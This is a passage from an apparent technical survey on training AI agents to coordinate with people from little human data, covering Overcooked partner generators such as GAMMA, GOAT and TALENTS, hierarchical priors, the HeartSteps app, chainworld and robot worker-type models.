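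In the main test, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with agents in the five original kitchens. Teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered significantly more soups than teams with a self-play, population-trained or clone-trained agent, and people preferred that agent to all three. The fictitious co-play agent also used the two pots about as evenly as people do, while the other agents strongly favoured one.

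Strouse and colleagues conclude that their method gives people a better partner without the cost of collecting human data. But the clone-trained agent's practice partner learned from only half of the five human games they recorded in each kitchen, whereas the clones in the 2019 study learned from six to nine games. They also used a little human data to develop fictitious co-play. They cloned a proxy from the other half of the games and used it as one of three groups of test partners to choose which agents to test with people.

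### Styles that a partner population misses

If a team in a kitchen has five free choices with two options each, such as which way to go round the counter and which pot to fill first, it can play in 2<sup>5</sup>, or 32, styles. If 32 self-play agents each settled on a style at random, they would cover about 20 of the styles on average. With ten such choices there are 1,024 styles, and 32 agents can cover at most about 3% of them.

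A collaborative agent may not need to meet every combination, because it can learn to respond to each choice separately. The bigger problem is that self-play favours habits that earn reward, so a clumsy habit that is common among people may not appear in any of the 32 agents. Strouse and colleagues warn that more complex games may require an unrealistically large population.

Other methods therefore reward the partners for being different. Maximum entropy population training gives agents a bonus for actions that the rest of the population rarely takes. CoMeDi trains each new partner to score well with a copy of itself but badly with the existing partners, so that it has to find a different convention. Both methods still produce a fixed set of partners.

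### GAMMA: a generator of partners

*Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, by Yancheng Liang, Daphne Chen and colleagues (2024), replaces the list with a model that can produce any number of partners. Their method, GAMMA, trains a variational autoencoder, which is a pair of neural networks, on 100,000 games between members of a simulated population.

The first network, the encoder, reads part of a game and describes the player's style with a latent vector of 16 numbers. It gives a bell curve for each number instead of a single value, because a short stretch of play leaves some doubt about the style. The second network, the decoder, receives a vector drawn from those curves and what the player has seen and done so far, and predicts the player's next action. Training maximises the average over games of

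Σ<sub>*t*</sub> ln *p*(*a*<sub>*t*</sub> | *z*, earlier play) − β × KL(*q*(*z* | game) ‖ *N*(0, *I*)).

Here *a*<sub>*t*</sub> is the player's action at step *t*, *z* is the latent vector, *q* is the encoder's set of bell curves, and *N*(0, *I*) is a bell curve with mean 0 and spread 1 for each number in the vector. The first term is the same as in behaviour cloning, except that the decoder also receives the player's style, encoded in *z*. The decoder can therefore tell cooks who go left from cooks who go right, whereas a behaviour clone has to average them.

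The second term is a KL penalty for moving away from the standard curve. For a single number with mean *m* and spread *s*, the divergence is ½(*m*² + *s*² − 1 − ln *s*²). It is 0 when the encoder returns the standard curve, and about 2.3 when it returns a mean of 2 and a spread of 0.5. Without the penalty, the encoder could place each game far from the others, and a vector drawn from the gaps might decode into nonsense. The penalty pulls the styles together around zero, so a vector between two known styles should produce a sensible mixture of both.

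The collaborative agent then trains by reinforcement learning to maximise

*J*(π) = average of *V*(π, μ<sub>*z*</sub>) over *z* drawn from *N*(0, *I*),

where μ<sub>*z*</sub> is the partner that the decoder produces from the vector *z*, and *V* is the expected reward that the agent π earns with that partner. Each training game uses a new vector and therefore a new partner. The Boltzmann policy distribution also turns random vectors into consistent players, but it derives them from the reward, while GAMMA learns them from recorded games.

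### Moving the generator towards people

So far the generator produces simulated styles in the same proportions as in the simulated games. To adjust it, Liang and colleagues run the human games through the encoder and average the resulting vectors to get *z̄*. They then draw training partners from *N*(*z̄*, *I*) instead of *N*(0, *I*). They call this human-adaptive sampling.

Suppose that higher values of one number in the vector mean more waiting, and that this number averages 1.8 in the human games. Only 3.6% of the partners drawn from the original curve wait at least as much as the average person. After the shift, half do. The agent then practises mostly with partners who have roughly human patience, but it still meets some who hardly wait at all.

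The adjustment needs few human games because it estimates only 16 numbers, while behaviour cloning has to fit thousands of weights to the same games. If each number has a standard deviation of about 1 across human games, its average has a standard error of 0.30 with 11 games and 0.16 with 37.

The average also doesn't show when people fall into two distinct groups. If half of people are at +2 and half at −2, the average is 0 and the sampling does not change, even though hardly anyone plays in the style at the centre. The shifted curve is a crude population model because it captures people's average position but not how they vary.

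Liang and colleagues also fine-tune the generator on the human games, which is riskier. In an early round of tests with people, retraining only the decoder led to an agent score of 104 points in the harder kitchen, compared with 34 when both networks were retrained. They attribute the lower score to overfitting to the few human games, and a larger β later removed much of the problem.

The paper describes its human data as 20 to 50 games. One appendix lists the 15 long games from the 2019 study for the Counter Circuit kitchen and 38 shorter games recorded for a new kitchen. Each set is roughly 40 minutes of play at the pace of the 2019 games. Another appendix lists 37 training games for Counter Circuit and 11 for the new kitchen, but these counts fit the totals only if the two kitchens are swapped.

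### Nine agents and 80 people

Liang and colleagues tested GAMMA with 80 people in Counter Circuit and in the new kitchen, a variant where cooks can make onion or tomato soup. A cook who puts the wrong ingredient in a pot can ruin the soup, so each player has to notice what the other is making. Each person played one-minute games with nine agents. The table shows the average team scores.

| Source of the practice partners | Counter Circuit, partners used directly | Counter Circuit, with GAMMA | Two-soup kitchen, partners used directly | Two-soup kitchen, with GAMMA |
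|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious co-play | 26 | 58 | 34 | 65 |
| CoMeDi | 57 | 72 | 27 | 35 |
| Maximum entropy population | 76 | 81 | 64 | 88 |
| Human games only | 54 | 60 | 85 | 78 |
| Maximum entropy population adjusted with human games | – | 91 | – | 93 |

The generator improved on every simulated population in both kitchens. In the two-soup kitchen, it raised the score from 64 to 88 with the same maximum entropy population. All the gains were significant except the 5-point gain with that population in Counter Circuit.

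GAMMA's generator can blend the styles it has seen, but it cannot supply a strategy that is missing from all of them. CoMeDi's low scores in the two-soup kitchen show this limit. CoMeDi avoids partners that sabotage each other, so it favours conventions that still allow recovery when two players mix them. An onion cook and a tomato cook can together fill a pot with a mixture that nobody can fix, and CoMeDi's population ended up without any tomato cooks. A generator trained on that population's games never produced a tomato cook either.

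Training with a clone of people did surprisingly well, given that fictitious co-play had seemed to make it obsolete. The clone-trained agent scored 85 in the two-soup kitchen, while the best agent trained directly with a simulated population scored 64. Even in Counter Circuit, it scored twice as high as the fictitious co-play agent, the reverse of what Strouse and colleagues had found. In each study, the losing method used less data or fewer partner agents than in its original version. Strouse and colleagues cloned people from two or three games per kitchen, and Liang and colleagues ran fictitious co-play with 8 self-play agents instead of 32.

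The agent adjusted with human games had the highest score in both kitchens, but its lead is smaller than the paper's text suggests. The text reports gains of 60% and 43% over the most competitive baselines. The paper's table of scores shows a gain of 20% over the maximum entropy agent in Counter Circuit, and a gain of 9% over the clone-trained agent in the two-soup kitchen, which was not significant (*p* = 0.43). The 60% figure matches the agent's lead over CoMeDi, the second-best baseline in Counter Circuit.

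Comparing the adjusted agent with the GAMMA agent trained on the same simulated population, but without the human games, shows what those games added. The difference is 10 points in Counter Circuit and 5 in the two-soup kitchen. Going by the paper's standard errors, the 5 points could easily be chance, and those errors are probably too small. One reported *p*-value is below 10<sup>−100</sup>, which is hard to explain with 80 people unless the analysis counted many related measurements as independent.

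### Choosing what to practise with

GAMMA draws partners at random, so the agent spends much of its training with partners it already plays well with. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues, 2025) introduces GOAT, which adds an adversary that searches a GAMMA-style generator for partners the agent plays badly with.

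A simple adversary would look for the partner with whom the agent scores lowest. In a trial, it found partners that stood still in a corner, which taught the agent nothing. GOAT's adversary maximises regret instead:

regret = partner's score with its own copy − partner's score with the agent.

A partner that stands still scores 0 with a copy of itself and perhaps 0 with the agent, so the regret is 0. A partner that scores 200 with its copy and 80 with the agent has a regret of 120. The adversary therefore selects partners that can cook but that the agent does not yet play well with. It cannot train them to sabotage the game, because the generator's weights are frozen and the adversary can only choose the latent vector.

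GOAT used no human games in training. In a test with 40 people in the same two kitchens, it outscored the clone-trained agent in both. It also scored 38% higher than the unadjusted GAMMA agent in the two-soup kitchen, but the two did not differ significantly in Counter Circuit. Chaudhary and colleagues report an even smaller *p*-value than Liang and colleagues, with half as many people, so their results also deserve caution. They did not compare GOAT with the version of GAMMA adjusted with human games. The two methods favour different training partners, since GOAT's adversary searches for difficult ones and the human games steer GAMMA towards common ones.

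Training in many Overcooked kitchens can also prepare an agent for new partners. Jha and colleagues first tested the idea in a small game where two players had to enter different goal squares. An agent that always plays on the same grid can learn "I go up, you go down", which fails with a partner who learned the opposite. When the starting positions and goals change every game, the agent has to learn a rule that depends on the situation instead. Agents trained this way came within 2.5% of a perfect score with new partners on a grid they had never seen. In Overcooked, fictitious co-play agents trained in a single kitchen scored zero in all 100 new kitchens.

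But varying the environment does not remove every convention. Zhang and colleagues used a game in which both players must go to the same one of two goals. Self-play agents trained with many goal positions still developed different preferences about which goal to choose. With new partners in new positions, they scored about half as much as an agent that had also practised with a population of partners. To make training with both varied positions and varied partners work, Zhang and colleagues had the agent predict the next state of the game, which requires it to anticipate its partner's move.

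They also measured how differently the members of each population acted in the same situations. CoMeDi's population was the most varied, at 0.43, and their own was the least, at 0.30. Yet their agent outscored the CoMeDi agent when playing with people in kitchens it had not trained in. The agents differed in other ways too, but the result suggests that the amount of variation in actions is a poor measure of useful variety. For example, two cooks who both carry onions all game can take very different routes and still need the same help.

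*POPGEN* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a language model to create partners that differ in meaningful ways. The model first describes many kinds of player in words, such as one who only brings onions to the pot. It then selects the best descriptions and writes a short program for each. The same model checks each program's play against its description, and a second model suggests corrections.

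An agent trained with these partners outscored self-play, fictitious co-play, maximum entropy and CoMeDi agents in Overcooked and three other games. It divided its work almost evenly between filling pots, starting them, fetching soup and serving it, while 68% of the CoMeDi agent's completed tasks were bringing onions. With its least compatible partner in Overcooked, it averaged 31 points, compared with at most 11 for the others, but its results varied widely between training runs.

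Teiletche and colleagues used no recorded human games. Some knowledge of people still comes from the language model, which learned from human writing, and they check, among other things, whether a real player might plausibly play the way a description says. The test partners were hand-written programs, so the experiment does not show whether the model correctly identifies plausible human play.

### Working out a partner's style during play

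All these methods prepare an agent for many partners before the game starts. During the game it has only one, and it plays better if it can work out which kind. Zhang and colleagues found that their agent does some of this without being told to. They could estimate from its internal state whether its partner was an early, middle or late version, and the estimate improved as the game went on. In one situation with two partly full pots, the agent put its onion in the nearer pot if its partner was skilled, but walked to the fuller one if its partner was a beginner, so that at least one soup would start cooking. When the agent played with people, the same estimate loosely followed how experienced they said they were.

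Liang and colleagues tried giving the agent an estimate of its partner's latent vector directly. The agent learned faster at first but then got worse. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) makes the task easier by sorting the latent vectors into a few clusters, each standing for one style. Its agent, TALENTS, learns a response to every cluster. During a game, it keeps a weight for each style *c* and updates the weights after every action of its partner:

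*w̃*<sub>*c*</sub> ∝ *w*<sub>*c*</sub> × *p*(action | *c*)<sup>η</sup>

new *w*<sub>*c*</sub> = (1 − α)*w̃*<sub>*c*</sub> + α/*K*.

If η is 1, the first line is Bayes' rule. The second line spreads a small share α of the total weight evenly over all *K* styles, so no style is ever ruled out.

This second step matters when people change their style during a game. Suppose a cook either carries onions or serves soup, and each action is four times as likely under the right style as under the wrong one. After ten actions typical of carrying onions, Bayes' rule alone gives odds of about a million to one for that style. If the cook then switches to serving, serving becomes the more likely style only after eleven serving actions. With α at 0.05, it takes three. The habit model had the same problem with the commuter who discovered a better route after forty days.

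The researchers tested this by replacing the partner halfway through a game. A version of TALENTS without the second step did not detect the change, and its reward fell. They then recruited 119 people, who each played three four-minute rounds with different agents. TALENTS, which was trained without any human games, earned significantly higher team scores than the unadjusted GAMMA agent and an agent trained directly with the simulated population.

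With simulated partners, TALENTS had trouble in the kitchen where neither cook can make soup alone. The agent trained directly with the population scored higher there in all three comparisons. The researchers suspect that many of the generated partners were unhelpful, so TALENTS rarely completed a soup during training and had little reward to learn from.

Real partners also walk out of sight, and *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that sees only part of the kitchen. It keeps an estimate of where its hidden partner is and what the partner tends to do. With 12 unfamiliar simulated partners in an open kitchen, it scored 249, against 166 for GOAT and 163 for GAMMA. In the kitchen where neither cook can make soup alone, it was hardly better than the other methods. Its practice partners came from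 simulated games, and the researchers tested it with people in one of their three environments.

Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, argue that an agent must do more than recognise a style and adapt to it, because it would then also adapt to a team that works badly. They built a pool of simulated teams, rated each one between 0 and 1, and trained a network to estimate how closely the current game resembles each team. The agent earns extra reward when the game comes to resemble better teams. For example, if the game looks 70% like a team rated 0.4 and 30% like one rated 0.9, its estimated quality is 0.55. If the shares reverse a few steps later, the quality rises to 0.75 and the agent earns a bonus proportional to the 0.20 increase.

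Sheng and Paleja used no data from the people their agent would play with. In a test with 30 participants, in teams of two people and one agent, it outscored agents that had only trained with varied partners. A third player adds many more ways to divide the work, so simulated populations probably miss more of what people do in such teams.

### Does Overcooked need human data?

The table lists the studies of two-player Overcooked. Several of the later studies used no human games and report better results than earlier methods, but only some included an agent trained with a clone of human players.

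| Study | Human games used to train its agent | People in the test | Result of a clone-trained agent in the same test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strouse and colleagues, fictitious co-play | None | 114 | Lower |
| Liang and colleagues, adjusted GAMMA | About 40 minutes of play per kitchen | 80 | Lower in Counter Circuit, not significantly different in the two-soup kitchen |
| Jha and colleagues, varied kitchens | None | 80 | Not included |
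| Chaudhary and colleagues, GOAT | None | 40 | Lower |
| TALENTS | None | 119 | Not included |
| Zhang and colleagues, varied kitchens and partners | None | 73 | Not included |
| Teiletche and colleagues, POPGEN | None | None | Not included |

Human games no longer seem necessary for making a good partner in these kitchens. GOAT outperformed the clone-trained agent even in the two-soup kitchen, where that agent had been the strongest baseline. In the study by Liang and colleagues, the GAMMA agent without human games already scored slightly higher than the clone-trained agent, with 88 points to 85.

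Only Liang and colleagues have come close to testing whether a few human games would improve these newer agents. Their adjustment added 10 points in one kitchen and an uncertain 5 in the other. None of the later studies in the table included the adjusted agent, so the best methods without human data have never been compared with the best method that uses it. Recording forty minutes of play also takes far less time than the day of computing that one GAMMA agent needs, so an engineer who can get such recordings has little reason to do without them.

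The results may not carry over to tasks where the reward is less clear. Everyone in Overcooked knows that the goal is to deliver soup, so agents that pursue this reward discover many of the strategies that people use. Strouse and colleagues accept that their method may produce poor partners if people don't approach a task the way its reward function assumes. For example, the fictitious co-play agent kept spoiling tomato soup for a player who disliked onions. A larger population that pursued only the official reward might not have included a cook with that preference, but a few games with such a player would have revealed it.

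## Learning a prior from a small group of people

The adjusted version of GAMMA used human games to estimate people's average style, but not how much people differ. A hierarchical model estimates both from a group and uses them as the prior for each new person. The group can be small, but then the differences between people are hard to measure.

### Combining one person's data with the group's

Suppose a robot has to predict how many seconds a cook takes to put soup on a plate. A hierarchical model assumes that each cook has a typical time θ, drawn from a population distribution, and that the cook's observed times *y* vary around it:

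θ ~ *N*(μ, τ²) and *y* ~ *N*(θ, σ²),

where *N* is a bell curve with the given mean and variance. The population mean is μ, τ² is the variance between people, and σ² is the variance within one person. If these three numbers are known, the best estimate for a cook with *n* observations is a weighted average:

*w* × (cook's own average) + (1 − *w*) × μ, with *w* = *n* / (*n* + σ²/τ²).

Statisticians call this partial pooling. Let the population mean be 20 seconds, the between-person variance 4 and the within-person variance 36. If a new cook averages 24 seconds over three observations, the cook's own data gets a weight of 0.25 and the estimate is 21 seconds. If the average is still 24 seconds after 27 observations, the weight is 0.75 and the estimate is 23 seconds. The table shows the expected squared error for a cook from this population.

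| Observations of the cook | Weight on own data | Error, population mean only | Error, own average only | Error, weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 4 | 12 | 3 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 27 | 0.75 | 4 | 1.3 | 1 |

The weighted average has an error of 36/(*n* + 9), compared with 36/*n* for the cook's own average. The prior therefore reduces the error as much as nine extra observations of each new cook would, much as the Beta priors for the cook at the counter counted as imaginary passes.

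### Why the spread is hard to estimate

In practice, the engineer has to estimate the between-person variance from the group. Suppose the group is five cooks with three observations each. Their averages would differ even if the cooks were identical, because each average has a variance of 36/3 = 12 from chance alone. If the true between-person variance is 4, the averages should have a variance of about 16, and the engineer can estimate the 4 by subtracting 12. But a variance calculated from only five averages is very uncertain. The estimate is zero or less in 44% of such groups, and more than twice the true value in another 29%. With 27 observations per cook, it is zero or less in only 9%.

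If the engineer sets the spread to zero, the robot gives no weight to the cook's own data and predicts 20 seconds however often it sees the cook take longer. Setting the spread too high gives too much weight to a few noisy observations. If the engineer takes the standard deviation between cooks to be 4 seconds instead of 2, the weight on the cook's data after three observations is 0.57 and the expected squared error is 4.7, higher than the 4 the robot would get by ignoring that data.

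*Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models* (Gelman, 2006) shows that the data can never rule out a spread of zero between groups (here, people). An analysis that starts by treating every spread as equally likely needs at least three groups to give a usable answer. With four or five, it tends to overestimate the spread and so pools too little information across groups. Eight is still few, and in a study of coaching for a school test in eight schools, the data fitted a wide range of standard deviations between schools, mostly below 20 points.

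Common software has the opposite problem because it reports the most likely spread, which is sometimes exactly zero. Gelman (2011) explains that a zero estimate usually reflects a lack of information, not strong evidence that the groups are alike. *Analysis of variance* points out that it also makes the estimates look more precise than they are. Gelman proposes a weak prior on the spread that excludes exactly zero and pulls down only unexpectedly large values. When the software would have reported zero, this prior gives an estimate about one standard error above zero.

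A human model usually has several parameters per person, so the engineer also needs to know how these parameters vary together across people, for example whether slow cooks also wait more. Five parameters have 15 variances and covariances, and ten have 55. Chung, Gelman and colleagues (2015) note in *Weakly Informative Prior for Point Estimation of Covariance Matrices in Hierarchical Models* that the usual estimates of these are often degenerate when there are few groups (here, people). So with a handful of people, it is sensible to let only one or two parameters differ between them.

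### Sharing data between users of a health app

*IntelligentPooling* (Tomkins, Liao and colleagues, 2020) applies partial pooling to HeartSteps, a phone app that encourages people to walk. Up to five times a day, an agent decides whether to suggest a short walk. Too many suggestions may lead people to ignore them or delete the app, and the same suggestion can work for one person but not another, even when their situations look the same.

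The agent predicts how much a person will walk in the next 30 minutes from features such as location, recent activity and whether it sends a suggestion. Person *i* has a list of weights for these features,

*w*<sub>*i*</sub> = *w*<sub>pop</sub> + *u*<sub>*i*</sub>,

where *w*<sub>pop</sub> is the same for everyone and *u*<sub>*i*</sub> is the person's own deviation. At each decision, the agent draws a set of weights at random from the posterior and takes the action that looks best under them. It therefore experiments more when it is unsure. At regular intervals it also re-estimates the spread of the deviations from everyone's data, an approach known as empirical Bayes.

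The estimated spread between users controls how much each user's data affects the estimates for the others. Suppose two users have ten observations each, and fitting them separately gives an estimated effect of a suggestion of 2 for one and 0 for the other. With a spread of zero, both get the same estimate, close to 1. As the spread grows, the estimates move towards 2 and 0.

Tomkins and colleagues first tested the agent on simulated users, whom they modelled on 41 adults from an earlier six-week trial. Each simulated trial had 32 users. In one version, the users belonged to two hidden groups. A walking suggestion was the better choice in 75% of situations for one group and in 25% for the other. The table shows how often each method sent the suggestion.

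| Method | Group with 75% | Group with 25% |
|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 49% | 46% |
| A separate model for each user | 65% | 49% |
| Gang of Bandits, given a rough map of which users are alike | 57% | 35% |
| IntelligentPooling | 59% | 36% |

IntelligentPooling separated the groups about as well as Gang of Bandits, although it was given no information about which users were similar and its bell curve does not describe two distinct groups. Overall, the reward it lost by not always making the best choice was 26% lower than for Gang of Bandits. The single model did very well when all users responded alike. The separate models learned slowly in every version.

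The researchers then tried the agent with ten real people in a 90-day trial for people with mildly raised blood pressure. It also used data from the first ten people to enrol, who had supplied 107 data points by the time the first new participant joined. The agent could make at most 450 decisions per person, but only about 23% were usable, for reasons such as recent exercise or a lost connection. With so few people, Tomkins and colleagues let only two weights differ between participants, one for how much they walked in general and one for how they responded to suggestions.

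In a later analysis of the same data, separate models for each person barely changed from their starting assumptions, while the pooled model learned faster. The pooled model's estimates also gave little sign that suggestions helped one participant, and a single model for everyone might have sent that person too many. Participants walked more after suggestions than at other times, but the agent chose when to send them and there was no comparison group. Tomkins and colleagues accept that the pilot shows only that the method is practical, not that it improves health.

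Data from earlier users may be particularly useful when responses change over time. In another simulation, users stopped responding well to suggestions in their seventh week. By week ten, a version of the agent that allowed for such changes still sent suggestions 30% of the time to the first users to enrol, but only 6% of the time to the last. The last users benefited from what the agent had learned by sending earlier users suggestions they no longer wanted.

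### A model with eleven parameters

Partial pooling reduces the data needed for each parameter, and an engineer can reduce the data needed further by using a model with few parameters. *Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks* (Nofshin, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) does this for tasks such as physiotherapy, which require effort long before they bring a benefit. An agent that supports a patient may get only tens to hundreds of interactions, while methods for training robots often need thousands.

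Their model, chainworld, treats recovery as a chain of steps towards a goal. A session of exercise is a burden but may move the patient one step forward. Skipping it risks losing progress or giving up altogether. The patient plans ahead, but values future rewards less than immediate ones. With *k* steps to go, the value of continuing is

*V*(*k*) = *Gx*<sup>*k*</sup> − *B*(1 − *x*<sup>*k*</sup>)/(1 − γ), with *x* = γ*p* / (1 − γ(1 − *p*)),

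where *G* is the value of the goal, *B* the burden of a session and *p* the chance that a session brings progress. The discount factor γ is the value of a reward one step in the future relative to the same reward now. The table shows *V* for a patient with *G* = 10, *B* = 1, *p* = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, and what happens when the agent halves the burden, for example with a small reward.

| Steps to the goal | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
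|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal burden | 6.4 | 3.4 | 1.0 | −1.0 | −2.7 | −4.0 |
| Burden halved | 7.3 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 1.7 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

If giving up is worth nothing to the patient, they exercise whenever the value is positive. They need no help in the last three steps, the agent can help when four or five steps remain, and this kind of help is not enough when six remain. Nofshin and colleagues prove that the best plan for the agent always has these three zones, though some may be empty. Conversely, they prove that for any person whose best support has these three zones, however complicated the person, some chainworld leads the agent to the same plan, so an inaccurate model of the person can still show the agent when to help.

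Nofshin and colleagues tested the agent on 200 simulated people, with 15 attempts each. When the people behaved as the chainworld model assumes, the agent came close to the best possible support faster than any of the five alternatives. A standard learning method without a human model needed hundreds of attempts to do better than choosing at random. They then made the model wrong in 12 ways, such as adding random changes to the discount factor. With small errors, chainworld beat the alternatives in at least nine of the 12 tests. It did clearly worse when its measure of progress towards the goal was wrong, so a physiotherapist would have to supply a good measure of recovery.

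The parameters have psychological meanings, but the agent cannot always tell their effects apart. Nofshin (2025), in *Human Models for Planning Behavioral Interventions with Reinforcement Learning*, notes that short-sighted people and people who care little about the goal can behave identically. For example, a second patient with a discount factor of 0.94 and a goal worth 8 would also exercise only in the last three steps. Raising the discount factor by 0.05, perhaps by asking the patient to imagine being well again, would get the first patient, but not the second, to exercise with four steps to go. The agent would have to see both patients in other situations, or try the intervention, to learn which kind of help works.

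When data is limited, a simpler model can work better than a more realistic one. Psychologists have found that people discount a reward *t* steps away roughly by 1/(1 + *kt*), whereas chainworld uses γ<sup>*t*</sup>. In simulations that Nofshin describes, agents learned to give better support with the simpler chainworld formula than with an approximation of the realistic one. Nofshin was still testing the approach with real people, in language learning, when the paper appeared.

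### Sorting workers into types

A bell curve suits people who differ by degree, but in some tasks people follow one of a few distinct strategies. *Efficient Model Learning for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (Nikolaidis, Gu and colleagues, 2014) presents a way for a robot to find these strategies without anyone labelling them. In the task studied, a person places three screws and a robot drills them. Eighteen people each gave three demonstrations, taking the robot's role to show what they wanted it to do.

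The method describes each type by a table of probabilities for the next action given the previous one. It starts with random tables, then alternates between assigning each demonstration to the table that makes it most probable and recalculating each table from its demonstrations, until the assignments stop changing. Nikolaidis and colleagues tried between two and ten types and penalised each type's extra parameters. With six possible actions and 54 demonstrations, for example, another type would be added only if it made the average demonstration about three times as probable. The method therefore tends to find few types in a small data set, even if people are more varied.

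It found two types of worker. "Safe" workers wanted the robot to wait until all the screws were in place, while "efficient" workers wanted it to drill each screw at once. When the researchers left out one person at a time and classified that person from their three demonstrations, the result matched an expert's label in 96.5% of cases. The robot then learned a reward function for each type from all of that type's demonstrations. In simulation, this helped when people placed screws in an order they had not demonstrated. A robot that had learned only from the person's own demonstrations did worse the more the person departed from those demonstrations, while the performance of the robot that used types did not change.

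*Efficient Model Learning from Joint-Action Demonstrations for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (Nikolaidis, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) describes a larger experiment, in which people polished a box that an industrial robot held and turned for them. The method sorted demonstrations from 15 people into four types, by which way the robot should move the box and whether it should tilt and lower it. The robot then worked with 36 new people and inferred each person's type from their hand movements. The researchers analysed data from 30 of them.

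| How the robot chose its movements | Average time | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| The person gave spoken commands | 107.4 s | 33.0 s |
| Types and rewards written by an expert | 111.4 s | 8.9 s |
| Types and rewards learned from demonstrations | 102.8 s | 8.3 s |

The differences in average time were not significant. Spoken commands were faster where the right movement was obvious, and the learned types were faster in two of the harder positions. People agreed more strongly that the robot anticipated their actions when it used the types than when they gave commands. They also found it more responsive with the learned types than with the expert's.

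But the researchers had told every participant to work from each of four positions, and the movement people wanted depended on where they stood. The robot was therefore mostly working out where a person was standing, rather than a lasting personal style. The experiment is good evidence that a robot can recognise a familiar pattern from a few movements, but weaker evidence that people fall into four types.

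A fixed type also helps little when people change what they are doing during the task. *Semi-Supervised Learning of Decision-Making Models for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Unhelkar, Li and Shah, 2019) lets the hidden variable change from moment to moment. In the paper's task, a person makes sandwiches while a robot tries to hand over missing ingredients, so the robot has to predict which cabinet or worktop the person will go to next. Training such a model normally requires someone to label the person's goal at every step, but Unhelkar and colleagues labelled only a quarter of the recordings and added general facts about the task, such as which goals cannot follow one another.

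The models were trained on recordings of three people, and the robot was tested with nine others. The robot made an average of 2.9 of the three handovers with the partly labelled model, 2.2 with a model written by hand and 1.4 with one trained on fully labelled recordings. The fully labelled model probably did worst because it relied on the recordings alone, which lacked some of the sequences that people use. In simulation, a model with few labels and no added facts about the task did no better at handovers than the fully labelled one, so the added facts seem to explain the partly labelled model's better results. The method reduced the labelling work but not the number of recordings, since all the models used the same ones.

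### Meta-learning as a hierarchical model

A neural network has thousands of weights, too many for the formulas above. Meta-learning offers a way to give each person their own network all the same. Grant and colleagues, whose result on early stopping justified treating initial weights as a prior, derived it while studying a method called MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning). If each task is to predict one person, MAML looks for initial weights θ that work well for everybody after a little training on their own data:

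φ<sub>*j*</sub> = θ − α∇*L*<sub>*j*</sub>(θ), with θ chosen to minimise the sum over people of *L*′<sub>*j*</sub>(φ<sub>*j*</sub>).

Here *L*<sub>*j*</sub> is the prediction error on some of person *j*'s data, *L*′<sub>*j*</sub> is the error on the rest, and α∇*L*<sub>*j*</sub> is one training step. Copying weights learned from optimal play gives a network a starting point that works for the task, while MAML optimizes the starting point for adapting to people.

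Grant and colleagues show that this is a form of empirical Bayes. The shared weights θ correspond to the population mean, and φ<sub>*j*</sub> is the estimate for one person. The size and number of training steps correspond to the spread, because they limit how far the estimate can move from the mean. In the earlier example with a single weight, where each step closes 10% of the gap, three steps give a person's own data a weight of 0.27 and 13 steps give it 0.75. These are close to the weights for the cook with 3 and 27 observations.

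The match is not complete, because MAML averages the error over a person's observations. In this simple case, three observations therefore count as much as 27 if the number of steps is fixed, so the engineer has to allow more steps when there is more data. MAML also finds a single best set of weights for each person without accounting for uncertainty about those weights. Grant and colleagues added a correction for this uncertainty, which improved results on a benchmark for learning from few examples, but the benchmark did not involve predicting people.

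Meta-learning also has to estimate thousands of shared weights from the group. Tomkins and colleagues point out that it may need many tasks, which here means many people, and that their own model suits the small numbers of participants in clinical studies. With 15 people, a hierarchical model with a few parameters is probably better.

### People the group does not represent

Some people fit none of the types that a robot has learned. A worker who wants the robot to start drilling after the second screw fits neither the "safe" nor the "efficient" type. More observations might make the robot more confident in one type, but it would still act at the wrong moment. Nikolaidis and colleagues suggest starting with the nearest type and then adjusting to the individual. This amounts to a hierarchical model with a population mean for each type.

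*Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska et al., 2026) presents an agent that describes a partner by a list of things the partner can or cannot do, without using types or population data. Five abilities are enough to describe 32 different partners. The agent simulates the game for many such lists and keeps those that best match what it saw. Because the abilities are not specific to one task, it can reuse them in the next. But in 225 recordings of 15 people playing Overcooked, people often did not follow the single plan that the agent expected from someone with their abilities. Comparing their play with a varied set of plans substantially improved the estimates. The researchers made these estimates after the games, so the study does not show whether people would have played better with the agent.

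A small group can also miss some types of people entirely. If one person in ten belongs to a certain type, a random group of 15 has a 21% chance of including none of them, and a random group of three has a 73% chance. Real groups are rarely random. The participants in the HeartSteps pilot came from one health provider in Seattle, and recruiting more people there would make the estimates more precise but no more valid elsewhere. Nofshin and colleagues say that engineers should consider fairness to subgroups when an agent personalises its support.

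A prior can make estimates less accurate for people the group does not represent. Suppose a cook with a weak hand typically takes 28 seconds to plate the soup, but the robot's population model has a mean of 20 seconds and a standard deviation of 2. After three observations, the weighted average of the population mean and the cook's own average has an expected squared error of 37, compared with 12 for the cook's own average alone. After 27 observations, the errors are 4.8 and 1.3.

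The robot could check whether a cook's times are plausible under its population model and drop the prior if they are not, but this check may need many observations. An average of 28 seconds over three observations is only two standard deviations from the model's prediction, and about one ordinary cook in 20 would be that far off by chance. After 27 observations, the same average would occur with only about one in 2,000. By then the robot can be fairly sure that the prior is wrong for this cook, but it has made poor predictions for most of those 27 plates.

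## Modelling one chess player from twenty games

A small group of people gives little information about how much people differ, but chess provides plenty. *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale* (Omi, Caccia and colleagues, 2025) reports that Lichess, a free website where people play one another, has a public database of over 6 billion games. Most players have contributed only a few games. The Maia models, which researchers have developed since 2020, compensate by using other people's games.

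Chess is competitive, and research on these models has mostly tested how well they predict people, not how well an agent works with people. But an agent with a new partner also has to predict one person from very little data.

### From rating levels to individuals

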